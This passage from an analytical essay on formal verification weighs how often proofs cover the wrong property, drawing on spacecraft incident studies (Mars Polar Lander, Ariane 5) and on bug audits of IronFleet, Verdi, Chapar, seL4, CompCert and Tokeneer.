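Her abstract gives 16 percent for programming errors, but the table supports 18 percent. The main text and NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin about the same incidents, also support 18 percent. Sixteen percent would be nine incidents instead of ten, so the abstract may come from an earlier draft with one incident classified differently.

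The categories overlap. All nine unknown-unknowns are also cases of missing code, and one incident, a 2020 outage at Amazon Web Services, is both missing code and a programming error. Another 24 incidents are neither. Some of these involved bad configuration data or mistaken operator commands, and in 11 the fault was in existing program logic.

The zero in the bottom row is relevant to formal verification because compilers and operating systems usually belong to a proof's trusted computing base, the parts it relies on without proving them. If the 55 incidents were a random sample, the true share of such faults could still be about 5 percent. Faults in tools may also be hard to recognize after a crash. Even so, the list gives an engineer with limited time more reason to look for missing behaviour than for compiler bugs.

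### Why missing code is not the same as a missing requirement

Prokop gives a reason to be cautious about reading the 40 percent as the share of incidents caused by missing requirements. Her example is from 2007, when F-22 fighters on their first deployment crossed the international date line and their computers crashed, so they lost navigation and communications. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement that the software take the date line into account, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. She thinks software requirements are in practice far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many such errors.

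Another reason to keep the two separate is that we cannot tell from missing code alone whether a proof would have helped. Everyone involved presumably wanted the F-22 to navigate wherever it flew, and this requirement covers the date line without mentioning it. If a specification had required the software to calculate the aircraft's position correctly at every longitude, the program would have violated it, and an attempted proof would have failed and exposed the problem. If the specification had covered only longitudes on one side of the date line, the proof could have succeeded even though the same code was missing.

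Prokop also states that her study describes how the software misbehaved, regardless of the root cause, and leaves why people programmed it that way to later research. "Missing code" describes the program, and a requirements error is one possible explanation for it.

The unknown-unknowns category is the most subjective, as she acknowledges. It is meant for problems that a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort, such as aerodynamic effects that engineers had studied but not fully understood. The nine incidents she puts in it include the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to faulty sensor input in two crashes that killed 346 people. That classification is hard to accept, because engineers know that sensors fail and can ask in advance what the software will do when one does. Even an unforeseeable gap in a specification counts towards P(W | V), the probability that a proven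 property was wrong.

### Mars Polar Lander

Prokop classifies the 1999 loss of Mars Polar Lander as missing code, with unexpected sensor input as the origin. The cause is not known for certain, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely sequence. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software apparently accepted it as a touchdown. When the software began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

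In Jackson and Zave's terms, the software relied on false domain knowledge, that a signal from a leg means the leg is on the ground. The assumption that an aircraft on a runway must have turning wheels is similar. In this case, though, some of the engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals, which is presumably why Prokop did not classify the loss as an unknown-unknown. The software requirements did not specifically describe these signals, so the software designers did not account for them.

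The fault can fairly be described as missing code, since a few lines to discard the early signal would probably have saved the lander. It is also fair to call it a missing requirement, although according to Leveson, the flight software was already required to protect against a premature touchdown signal. The system-level requirements did not state which events this protection was for, and what engineers had learned about the sensors in testing did not reach everyone who needed it.

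Whether a proof would have exposed the fault therefore depends on what the engineer was trying to prove. An engineer working from the general requirement would have tried to prove that no premature signal could stop the engines, and the proof would have failed. But an engineer who formalized only the rule for a normal landing could have proved that the engines stop within 50 milliseconds of a touchdown signal and missed the fault, because the software would have obeyed that rule even in the crash.

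### Ariane 5

Prokop treats the loss of Ariane 5 differently, as a programming error rather than missing code. On its first flight, in June 1996, the European launcher veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, then broke up and exploded. Its guidance software had tried to convert a floating-point number into an integer format too small for it. The program had no protection against the resulting overflow, so the guidance computer shut itself down. The backup computer did the same when it processed the same value.

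Ariane 5 also seems to belong among the 22 missing-code incidents. Prokop's test for missing code is whether additional code could have averted the problem, and a check on the size of the number would have done so. The label it was given still makes sense, because an unprotected conversion is a textbook programming mistake.

Leveson attributes the Ariane 5 failure to specification and design errors. The developers had reused the software from Ariane 4, and the part that failed was an alignment function that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after take-off. They had kept it for "commonality" with the older rocket. The shutdown was also deliberate, because the engineers had designed the error handling for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to turn off a broken computer and switch to another. Switching doesn't help when both computers run the same software and receive the same input,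 because the backup will fail in the same way.

A proof that the conversion could never overflow would have needed an assumption about how large the number could get. With the range expected on Ariane 4, the proof could have succeeded, but the rocket would still have been lost because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory that produced larger values. With the right range for Ariane 5, the proof would have failed and revealed the overflow. The error is in the code if the programmers had been told to handle the new trajectory, and otherwise in the specification.

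### How reclassification changes the total

Moving Ariane 5 into the missing-code category would raise the total only from 22 to 23, or from 40 to 42 percent. A rule that affects a whole group of incidents changes the total much more.

| What counts as a possible requirements or specification error | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code, excluding unknown-unknowns | 13 | 24% |
| All missing code | 22 | 40% |
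| All missing code and Ariane 5 | 23 | 42% |
| The above, plus 11 cases of faulty logic not classified as programming errors | 34 | 62% |
| The above, plus six mistaken commands | 40 | 73% |

The 11 cases of faulty logic are included because Prokop's questions do not single out software that did exactly what a mistaken requirement called for. Such software would not necessarily need more code, and its programmers might have made no mistake. The 11 include a radiation therapy machine that gave lethal doses when users entered data in a counterclockwise direction, and the lunar lander Beresheet, whose computer rebooted during the descent and shut down the engine. Some of the 11 may have been requirements errors and others were probably ordinary logic mistakes, so counting all of them gives only an upper limit for this group.

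The mistaken commands are harder to classify as specification faults because people issued them, but software can sometimes reject a dangerous command. The Phobos-1 spacecraft was lost in 1988 after operators sent it an erroneous command that Prokop describes as "unchecked". Under Lutz's recommendation of defensive design, the software would have been required to check the command. An analyst who agrees with Lutz could call the lack of a check a missing requirement, while one who expects operators to check their own commands would not.

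The choice of rule changes the estimate more than the uncertainty from sample size does. If the incidents are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for 22 out of 55 is about 28 to 53 percent. The totals in the table range from 24 to 73 percent depending only on the rule applied to the same evidence.

### Do flawed requirements cause almost all software-related accidents?

Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, makes a much stronger claim than either collection does. She writes that almost all software-related accidents in aerospace and other industries have been related to flawed requirements and misunderstandings about what the software should do. In her view, the software usually did what its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole. She bases this on her experience with accidents, including the five spacecraft losses in her paper, and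 on Lutz's study of errors found in testing.

Mars Polar Lander clearly fits the claim, and Ariane 5 fits it on her account of the causes. Mars Climate Orbiter is harder to judge. NASA lost it in 1999 because a file of thruster data was in English units where the navigation software needed metric ones. Leveson compares three explanations:

- The official investigators recommended that the programmers receive more training in following the interface specification, which implies that the specification was adequate.
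- James Oberg, writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, claimed that JPL had never specified the units.
- The developers said that the specification did require metric units. They had adapted an equation from an earlier spacecraft for a different thruster and had not noticed that it contained a conversion factor of 4.45.

If Oberg was right, the loss was due to a specification error, which a proof might not have caught. But if the developers were right, the program violated its specification, and a proof that covered the units would have exposed the mistake.

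The other two losses fit the claim less well. In 1999, a software engineer entered an incorrect constant into a data file for a Titan rocket's upper stage, which left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. The development process failed to catch the mistake, but it was a data-entry error rather than a misunderstanding about the rocket. The SOHO solar observatory lost contact with Earth in 1998 after errors in modified ground software combined with mistakes by its operators. Of the five losses, two fit the claim well and a third possibly does.

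But Leveson's wording is broader than this test. She says accidents were "related to" flawed requirements, and she found references to inadequate specification practices in all five accident reports. HSE allowed only one primary cause per incident, so poor specifications could have contributed to many of the incidents outside its 44 percent without being counted.

HSE's figures also include problems that have little to do with Leveson's claim, such as poor maintenance. A fairer comparison would exclude installation, operation and later changes, leaving 20 incidents caused by mistakes in the original specification, design or implementation. Specification accounts for 15 of these, or 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 53 to 89 percent. This is decent evidence that flawed specifications cause most problems that begin during development, provided HSE's old and broadly defined cases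 are a reasonable guide to software.

Prokop's dataset supports one part of Leveson's argument well. Leveson writes that nearly all the software-related accidents she knew of happened because the software did something wrong, not because it stopped working. In Prokop's data, 47 of the 55 incidents (85 percent) involved wrong output, and only eight involved software that stopped producing output. But software can produce wrong output even when its requirements are correct. In 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile because a rounding error had grown over time, and 28 soldiers died. The system's intended behavior was already clear, and Prokop classifies the fault as a programming error.

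If Prokop classified all ten programming errors correctly, at most 45 of the 55 incidents, or 82 percent, could be due to flawed requirements, and only if every incorrect data file and mistaken command is also blamed on requirements. "Almost all" is therefore too strong for this dataset, and "most" depends on including many of the 11 cases of faulty logic. Better accident reports could settle some of these cases. Leveson found that several investigation boards had blamed software without examining its development in any depth, so they did not explain why anyone had made the error.

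## Specification errors in three verified distributed systems

Lutz, HSE and Prokop all started from recorded errors or incidents, so their collections cannot show how often a completed proof covers the wrong property. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for bugs in three systems whose developers had finished machine-checked proofs. They did not choose the systems because something had gone wrong, so their sample could include systems without specification errors, and they found no such errors in one of the three.

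### What the developers had proved

A distributed system is a group of computers that provide a service together over a network, often so that the service keeps running when one of them fails. Such systems are hard to program because machines can crash at any moment and the network can lose, delay, reorder or duplicate messages.

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe the first system in *IronFleet*. Fonseca and colleagues studied the part of it that is a library for running copies of a program on several machines and giving every copy the same requests in the same order. Its developers proved linearizability, which they define as producing the same outputs as a single machine that runs the program and handles requests one at a time. They also proved that a client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, provided that enough machines keep running, the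 network eventually delivers messages promptly, and a few other conditions hold.

Verdi, from the University of Washington, provides a similar service using a different protocol, Raft. Wilcox, Woos and colleagues (2015) presented a proof of linearizability in *Verdi*. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues (2016) proved a further property of Raft in *Planning for change in a formal verification of the Raft consensus protocol* and connected it to the earlier work, which extended the guarantee to the implementation. Neither Verdi's developers nor Chapar's tried to prove that a server ever answers.

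Chapar, from MIT, is a key-value store, where clients save values under names and look them up later. Its developers proved a weaker property, causal consistency. Under this property, if Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who sees the message can also see the photo. The developers also checked small client programs with a model checker, which explores a program's possible executions.

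### Eight months of searching

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs. They examined whole servers, including the unverified parts, along with the specifications and the verification tools. They read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions each system made, and formed hypotheses about what might be missing or wrong. They also ran the servers with a fuzzer, which automatically duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes halfway, and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they checked all three for known bugs from unverified systems. The developers confirmed all the problems they reported.

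| System | Lines of code | Specification bugs | Tool bugs | Shim-layer bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 108,000 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The text of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but its table lists three, and only three brings the total to 16.

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. In one shim bug, Verdi's server erased the old snapshot of its state from disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

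Two of Chapar's shim bugs come close to being specification errors. The verified algorithms assume a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A lost packet could hide an update indefinitely, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data, which violates causal consistency. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the proof relied on false domain knowledge. But an analyst could equally blame the shim, which is also software, for not providing the reliable delivery that the verified code needed. Chapar's developers suggested fixes consistent with both views, including abandoning UDP and modelling the network more realistically.

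All three tool bugs affected IronFleet. The worst was in the program that managed the verification. If the prover crashed, this program could report that any code had passed, even code that asserted something false. Another bug, a mismatch between 32-bit and 64-bit files, made the prover crash. Bugs like these cast doubt on V, the event that someone really completed the proof, but not on whether the property was right.

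Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, and found none. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports filed over one year for four unverified systems. Twelve described protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. At that rate, about 2 percent, 16 bugs would probably include no protocol bug. But most of the 555 reports concerned storage and management tools, many of them features that the verified prototypes lack. Protocol bugs made up 12 of the 58 reports on protocols, communication, recovery and logging, or 21 percent. If the verified servers had the same mix, the chance that 11 server bugs would include no protocol bug would be about 8 percent. This is modest evidence that the proofs prevented protocol bugs, and the team cautions against comparing the counts directly because the systems and search methods were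 so different.

### IronFleet and the repeated request

A client that gets no reply from a server can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply, so it resends the request. If the request was "add 1 to the counter" and the servers carry out both copies, the counter ends up one too high. Libraries like IronFleet's usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring any they have already handled. Engineers call the resulting guarantee exactly-once execution.

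IronFleet's code executed each client request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. The specification requires only the outputs that a single machine would produce, and a single machine that received the same "add 1" request twice could correctly add 1 both times. To show this, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to stop it filtering out duplicates. The altered program still passed verification, so a programmer could have broken the filter by accident without the proof revealing it. The original servers handled duplicates correctly, so nobody had observed a failure.

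Like the earlier example of an alarm that sounds "eventually", this specification was too weak. It was only 85 lines long, and Hawblitzel and colleagues described it as easy to inspect for correctness, but Fonseca and colleagues report that the gap was not obvious to them at first. Even when a specification is short, reading it reveals a missing requirement only if the reader thinks of that requirement.

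The IronFleet developers confirmed that the specification left out exactly-once execution but did not consider this a bug. They replied that:

- linearizability, as they understood it, does not include exactly-once execution;
- the application running on top of the library could remove duplicates itself;
- they had already known about the omission.

They then added a comment to the source code to make clear that the specification does not cover it.

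This reply is partly convincing, because a specification can leave something out on purpose and a library can reasonably leave some jobs to its applications. Hawblitzel and colleagues list a "reply cache" among the library's features and say it avoids unnecessary work. If the cache removed the duplicates, they presented it as a way to save work and did not include it in the guarantee.

The point about definitions is less conclusive. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, Lee, Park and colleagues describe a mechanism for exactly-once execution that makes it easy to turn non-linearizable operations into linearizable ones. They presented it at the same 2015 conference as IronFleet, so two groups of specialists used "linearizable" differently at the same event. A customer told only that the system was linearizable could have understood the word in either sense.

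IronFleet's example application, a counter, is also evidence against the suggestion that applications could handle duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues combined the counter's specification with the library's and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. The counter's specification did not rule out repeated execution either, even though the same developers had supplied both specifications.

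Whether users knew about the omission matters more than whether the developers did. Wilcox and colleagues wrote that they were leaving proofs of liveness, which would show that the system eventually does something useful, for future work, so someone who needs a guaranteed reply can see that Verdi's proof does not guarantee one. IronFleet's developers added their comment only after the bug report. The property they proved may have been the right one for an application that removes its own duplicates, but it was the wrong one for an application that needs each request carried out once and does not remove duplicates itself, whatever the developers had intended. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, one of whom had helped develop IronFleet, later described the study as having found two bugs in specifications and did not repeat the objection.

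### Chapar's test that could not fail

The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's client programs, which was based on the photo example. One client stores a photo and then the message "Uploaded". Another client reads the message and, if it is "Uploaded", reads the photo. Causal consistency guarantees that the photo is there, so the program should report a fault if it is missing.

Instead, the program reported a fault if the message, rather than the photo, was missing. It had just confirmed that the message said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail, even if the store had lost every photo. This is a specification error of the trivially true kind.

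The developers agreed to fix the error by testing the variable `photo` instead of `post`. The first page of the Chapar paper, which Fonseca and colleagues reproduce in their slides, gives the correct condition. The developers evidently knew what they wanted to check, and the mistake probably arose when somebody wrote the condition in code. A reviewer who read only the published description would not have found the error.

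This bug was narrower than IronFleet's. It undermined a check on one example client and did not affect the proof that the store itself was causally consistent. But no other assertion in the program made the intended check, so the model checker's success was not evidence that this client would always find the photo.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues propose two ways to test a specification. One is negative testing, in which engineers deliberately break the code and run the verifier again. If the proof fails, the specification required the behavior they broke. If the proof still succeeds, the specification did not require that behavior, and a person has to decide whether it should have.

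Their tool changes code written in Dafny, the language of IronFleet's verified code, by altering part of a condition, blocking an update to a data structure, or disabling a whole statement. A developer selects the functions to test and limits the number of changes, and the tool picks changes at random. In a trial on three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that turned off the duplicate filter and still passed verification. This was difficult partly because IronFleet's proof links the running code to an abstract description of the protocol, so the tool had to make matching changes in both.

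The trial shows that the tool can rediscover a gap when its users know roughly where to look. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the search could take a lot of computing time without such guidance. Someone also has to review the results, because a change that passes verification can be harmless, for example if it only removes a time-saving shortcut.

A more serious limitation is that negative testing finds a missing requirement only if the code already meets it. IronFleet's programmers had written a duplicate filter, so there was code to break. The water-supply alarm has no code for a closed valve. If an engineer deleted the instruction that switches the alarm on, the proof would fail and the specification would appear strong enough. Engineers had to change the Mars rovers' flight software to address 46 missing requirements, so those were probably more like the closed valve than the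 duplicate filter.

The other method, specification checking, does not depend on the code. An engineer tries to prove consequences of the specification and sees whether they make sense. One such proof showed that an operation could leave IronFleet's counter at any value. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that these tests come from developers who did not write the specification, so that the same misunderstanding is less likely to affect both.

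An engineer trying to prove that the alarm sounds whenever the supply is off would have to write down the false assumption that links the supply to the gauge. Someone who knows the pipes could then question that assumption.

Fonseca and colleagues combined these methods with their other tests in a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It detects IronFleet's specification bug but not Chapar's. Later audits, including *IronSpec* and *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025), have extended the idea of deliberate changes.

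### Several error rates from the same study

The two specification bugs support very different figures, depending on the question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of the bugs were in specifications? | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| How many systems had a specification bug? | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| How many had one in the main specification of the server? | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| How many if the IronFleet developers' reply is right? | 0 of 3 |
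| How many specification bugs made the existing servers fail? | 0 of 2 |

The 13 percent figure, like the shares of spacecraft errors, depends on the number of other errors. Without Verdi's eight shim bugs, it would be 25 percent, even if the specifications were the same.

The counts of systems are closer to P(W | V), the probability that the property was wrong given a completed proof, because all three systems had completed proofs. But three systems are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of verified systems, the 95 percent interval for 2 out of 3 would run from about 21 to 94 percent, and even 0 out of 3 would be compatible with a true rate of 56 percent. The systems were not a random sample, and the team may have missed some specification errors, particularly any where the code made the same mistake.

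Fonseca and colleagues explain why a specification bug need not cause a failure. Verified code can violate the property its developers wanted only if the programmers make an error and the specification or the verifier has a flaw that lets it through. IronFleet's specification had such a flaw, but the code had no matching error until the team introduced one with its seven-line change. This redundancy is a benefit of verification, but it is weaker when the same misunderstanding shapes both the specification and the code.

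### From research prototypes to safety-critical products

None of the three systems is a safety-critical product. Fonseca and colleagues call them research prototypes and warn that conclusions from such small numbers require care. The rate of specification errors in safety-critical products could be higher or lower than in these prototypes.

Specification errors may be more common in safety-critical software than in these three systems. Researchers had studied linearizability and causal consistency for years before anyone built the systems, while someone who specifies an infusion pump has to work out what a particular device should do for patients and nurses, with less existing theory to borrow. The prototypes also had no sensors or machinery, so the study could find false assumptions about networks and disks, but not errors like those involving the wet runway at Warsaw or the false touchdown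 signal on Mars Polar Lander. However, a safety-critical product normally goes through a hazard analysis and independent review, which might catch an omission like IronFleet's.

The choice of property would also have to change. Verdi's developers proved that the servers never give clients inconsistent answers. A crashed server gives no answers, so most of the shim bugs stopped the service without contradicting the kind of property the developers had set out to prove. But engineers need to prevent a reactor's shutdown system from failing to respond. A proof that the system never acts wrongly would be a proof of the wrong property unless someone also established that it acts when needed.

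The lesson that expertise and a short specification are not enough to rule out a specification error does carry over to safety-critical software. IronFleet's developers were specialists and their specification was 85 lines long, but outsiders still found that it omitted behaviour many users would have expected it to cover. Faria (2017), the director of a safety consultancy, responded to the study on an email list for system-safety engineers. He wrote that the proofs keep their value but that engineers need to consider everything outside them and look at the system as a whole. The study suggests that an assessor with limited time could begin with specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, because the bugs were concentrated there and these parts typically amount to only a few hundred lines of code.

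## Specification errors in seL4, CompCert and Tokeneer

Fonseca and colleagues spent eight months on three research prototypes. People have used or studied some better-known verified systems for much longer, including the operating-system kernel seL4, the C compiler CompCert, and Tokeneer, a program that controls the door of a secure room. The developers found many errors while working on the proofs, and other people found a few more afterwards. Only the later errors count towards P(W | V), the probability that the property was wrong given a completed proof, because the finished proof covers the corrected specification. The earlier errors still show how often capable people get a specification wrong at first.

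### What the seL4 proof changed

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls how programs share memory and processor time. seL4 is a small one, with 8,700 lines of C when its developers completed the main proof in 2009. They had described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification stated what each operation does, an executable specification added the data structures and algorithms, and the third level was the C code itself. They first proved that the executable specification agreed with the abstract one, then that the C code agreed with the executable one.

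| Stage | What the team found or changed |
|---|---|
| Student projects and a port to another processor, before the code proof began in earnest | 16 defects in the code |
| Proof relating the two specifications | About 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one |
| Proof relating the code to the executable specification | 144 defects in the code, and 54 other code changes to help the proof |

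About half of the 500 specification changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof more convenient. There were therefore roughly 250 bug-related changes, compared with 160 defects in the code. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since a single bug could have required a change to both specifications, but they suggest that the first drafts of the specifications were no more reliable than the code.

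In the specifications, the developers had mostly left out checks on user input, overlooked side effects in the middle of an operation, or assumed too much about what would be true while the kernel was running. The code errors were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification, and code that nobody had updated after a change. For example, an ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of code compared the result with a null value.

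During the code proof, the team also made 44 changes to the specifications to make the proof easier and 34 to correct small omissions. The 34 changes added limits of the implementation, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, which the specifications should have shown to users.

The proof exposed these errors because two descriptions of the kernel disagreed, so it could not reveal anything that both omitted. The developers acknowledged in 2009 that their proof did not guarantee that the specification described what users expected. The seL4 project still warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

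### seL4 since 2009

seL4's page on its proofs reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing, use and deployment. Developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. This is a remarkable record, but a functional-correctness defect is by definition a departure from the specification, which is exactly what the proof rules out. The zero is good evidence that the proof is sound and says little about whether the specification is right. An omission like IronFleet's, where the specification did not require the servers to ignore repeated requests, would not count as a defect of this kind.

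Some of the tests do check the specification, by confirming that the kernel's interface is what the developers intended. The project does not report how many mistakes these tests have found, so there is no count of specification errors to compare with its count of zero.

The seL4 project has found small defects in every kind of unverified code or assumption that the verified versions of the kernel depend on, including assumptions about the hardware, assumptions about the compiler, and the code that starts the kernel. The hardware assumptions matter most here because the processor is a large part of a kernel's environment, so a false assumption about it is an error in domain knowledge.

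In a mailing-list thread, Hugo V.C. (2024) asked about two vulnerabilities that seL4's developers had fixed in version 13.0.0. Both were in parts of the kernel that the proofs did not cover.

- On 64-bit ARM processors, a program could ask the kernel to discard cached data for a page of memory that the program was allowed only to read. The processor requires write access for this operation, so it raised a fault and the kernel halted. Every version from 5.0.0 until the fix had the problem.
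- On systems with several processor cores, the kernel could try to use a null pointer, meaning a memory address that refers to nothing. This affected versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0.

Indan Zupancic, who analyzed both bugs in the thread, thought verification would have found the null pointer. He attributed the other bug to seL4 being more permissive than the hardware. A proof of that code could have succeeded under a model in which the processor always accepts the operation, and the kernel would still have halted.

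Hugo V.C. was worried only about whether an attacker could take control of the kernel, not about a halt. Someone using seL4 in a flight computer would presumably worry about a halt too, so whether the halt violates a requirement depends on the user, as it did with IronFleet's repeated requests.

The seL4 team has also tested its specification by trying to prove further properties of it, much as Fonseca and colleagues recommend. One is confidentiality, which means programs cannot learn information without permission. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reported at one stage that it had proved confidentiality for about 98 percent of seL4 and that the remaining functions would require changes to the kernel. Those changes may have been for the sake of the proof, since the team also reported finding no information-flow problems that required code changes.

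### Six CPU-years of testing CompCert

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. It comes with a machine-checked proof that these instructions behave like the original program, provided that the program does nothing C leaves undefined. The requirement is unusually easy to state because everyone wants a compiler to preserve a program's meaning. But to formalize it, the developers had to describe C and each type of processor mathematically, and they could have made mistakes in either description.

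In 2011, the developers of Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, published the results of three years of testing 11 compilers. They gave the same program to several compilers, ran the translations, and investigated any compiler whose result differed from the others. They reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers. They found far fewer in CompCert:

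| Part of CompCert | What Csmith revealed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified front end, which reads the C program | Six bugs | Wrong code without any warning |
| Formal description of the PowerPC processor | A missing limit, which led to two bugs | The assembler rejected the output |
| Verified optimizations | No wrong-code bugs | None |

They also found a handful of inputs that made CompCert crash.

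The missing PowerPC limit was a "too weak" specification error. Some instructions hold a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the formal description omitted this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432 without contradicting its proof. The developers had relied on the assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, to catch such values, and it did. As with IronFleet, the omission was partly a decision to leave a job to another component.

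CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the verified part of the compiler. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the development version, though it found them in every other compiler tested. However, Csmith's developers designed it mainly to test optimizations and described it as rather poor at finding departures from the C standard. The testing was therefore most thorough in the part of CompCert that the proof covered best, and the results were weaker evidence that CompCert's formal description of C was correct.

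CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Csmith later found missing cases that made CompCert stop with an internal error, according to what appears to be a CompCert developer's reply to Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*. These errors were a nuisance but not dangerous, because a compiler that stops does not produce an incorrect program.

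### Mistakes in the description of the processor

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the places where errors could still make CompCert generate wrong code. Most of the problems it discusses were in the unverified final step, which expands and prints the processor instructions, but several were in the formal description of the processor. None of them was in the verified parts.

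One group of mistakes involved registers, the small storage locations inside a processor. Some operations in CompCert's description stand for several real instructions, which may use additional registers as scratch space and overwrite their contents. The description has to list those registers so that the compiler does not keep values it still needs in them. The list was incomplete for three processor families (ARM, its 64-bit version AArch64, and RISC-V).

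These omissions apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert happened not to store lasting data in the missing registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a developer could have added a common optimization and proved it correct, and the compiler would still have generated wrong code. The optimization skips saving the return address in functions that do not call others, and some of the operations overwrote the register that holds that address. IronFleet's specification had a similar weakness.

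A mistake in CompCert-KVX, a version of the compiler for another processor, arose from two meanings of "incorrect address". The processor's manual stated that a certain kind of load instruction returns 0 if the address is incorrect, and the developers copied this rule into their formal description. The processor treats an address as incorrect only if the program cannot access the page of memory containing it. CompCert also treats an address just past the end of a variable as incorrect, but the processor may load a value other than 0 from there. The manual was accurate, but the developers' rule was false for some addresses, and they could have used it to prove an incorrect optimization correct. They later changed the rule to allow any value.

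CompCert also assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. A verified optimization could therefore remove a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that did.

A more serious error was a programming mistake in CompCert's unverified code, not a specification error. On four processor families, a faulty test of whether two registers were the same led CompCert to generate wrong code for copying blocks of memory, without warning.

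That copying step is now relevant to nuclear safety. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert to compile software for systems that shut down reactors. The software contains long sequences of memory copies, which the official compiler still expands with unverified code. Berard and Kreckel have written a proved replacement in another version of CompCert, mainly to make the copies faster.

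Framatome's engineers specify the software by drawing diagrams of connected function blocks. A program translates the diagrams into C, and an independently written checker confirms that the C code has the same blocks and connections. CompCert then compiles the C code. If an engineer draws a connection that is wrong for the reactor, the checker will accept it and CompCert will preserve it. Engineers can look for such mistakes by connecting the C code to a simulation of the plant.

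### Tokeneer's defects

The US National Security Agency commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether a company could develop highly secure software at a reasonable cost. The British company Praxis rebuilt the part of an existing system that unlocks a door for people with a valid smart card and a matching fingerprint. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time completed it in 260 person-days. The core program had 9,939 lines of code, and its formal specification ran to about 100 pages. Independent testers found no defects in the core but logged two failures, both due to information missing from the user manual.

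The NSA released the project's documents and code in 2008. By 2011, people who examined them had found five defects in the core software, according to Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*. Two were harmless in the code as it stood, and three could have made the system insecure. Barnes explains how the team might have found those three:

| What could have revealed the defect | What this suggests about its origin |
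|---|---|
| Newer versions of the same tools, on their strictest settings | Probably an error in the code |
| A proof that the code satisfied the remaining security properties | The code violated a property that the team had stated but not proved |
| A closer look at which parts of the code the tests had exercised | Probably an error in the code, though this is less certain |

None of the three defects is clearly a requirements or specification error. AdaCore, which develops the verification tools, describes a serious defect that may be the first of them. The program multiplied a duration by 10 and then checked whether the result was in the permitted range, but a large enough duration would produce a number too big for the computer to represent before the check could catch it. The team had chosen the right property to prove for the second defect, but nobody finished the proof, so it did not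 help.

The total for Tokeneer is uncertain. *Usability of AutoProof* (2016) gives four bugs instead of five. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis read one of the largest source files and found what he thought was a logic error. In *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, a 2017 email to a system-safety list, Jones links to a 2010 paper that he says found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. If all 20 were real defects in Tokeneer's core, the usual count is much too low.

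Tokeneer also had a gap between its intended security properties and the formalized ones. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) notes that the developers stated six security properties, left one unformalized, and gave informal proofs for the others. The newer work includes an automated proof of the most important property. It also proves several related properties, which together strengthen the case that the intended property holds, so the researchers evidently did not think that proving the original formula was enough.

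AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes how engineers returned to the code with newer tools and reduced the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39, which they justified by hand. They also inserted four vulnerabilities, including a back door and an information leak, and the tools detected all four. This is a small version of the negative testing that Fonseca and colleagues propose, although AdaCore chose which vulnerabilities to insert.

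### Few errors or few people looking

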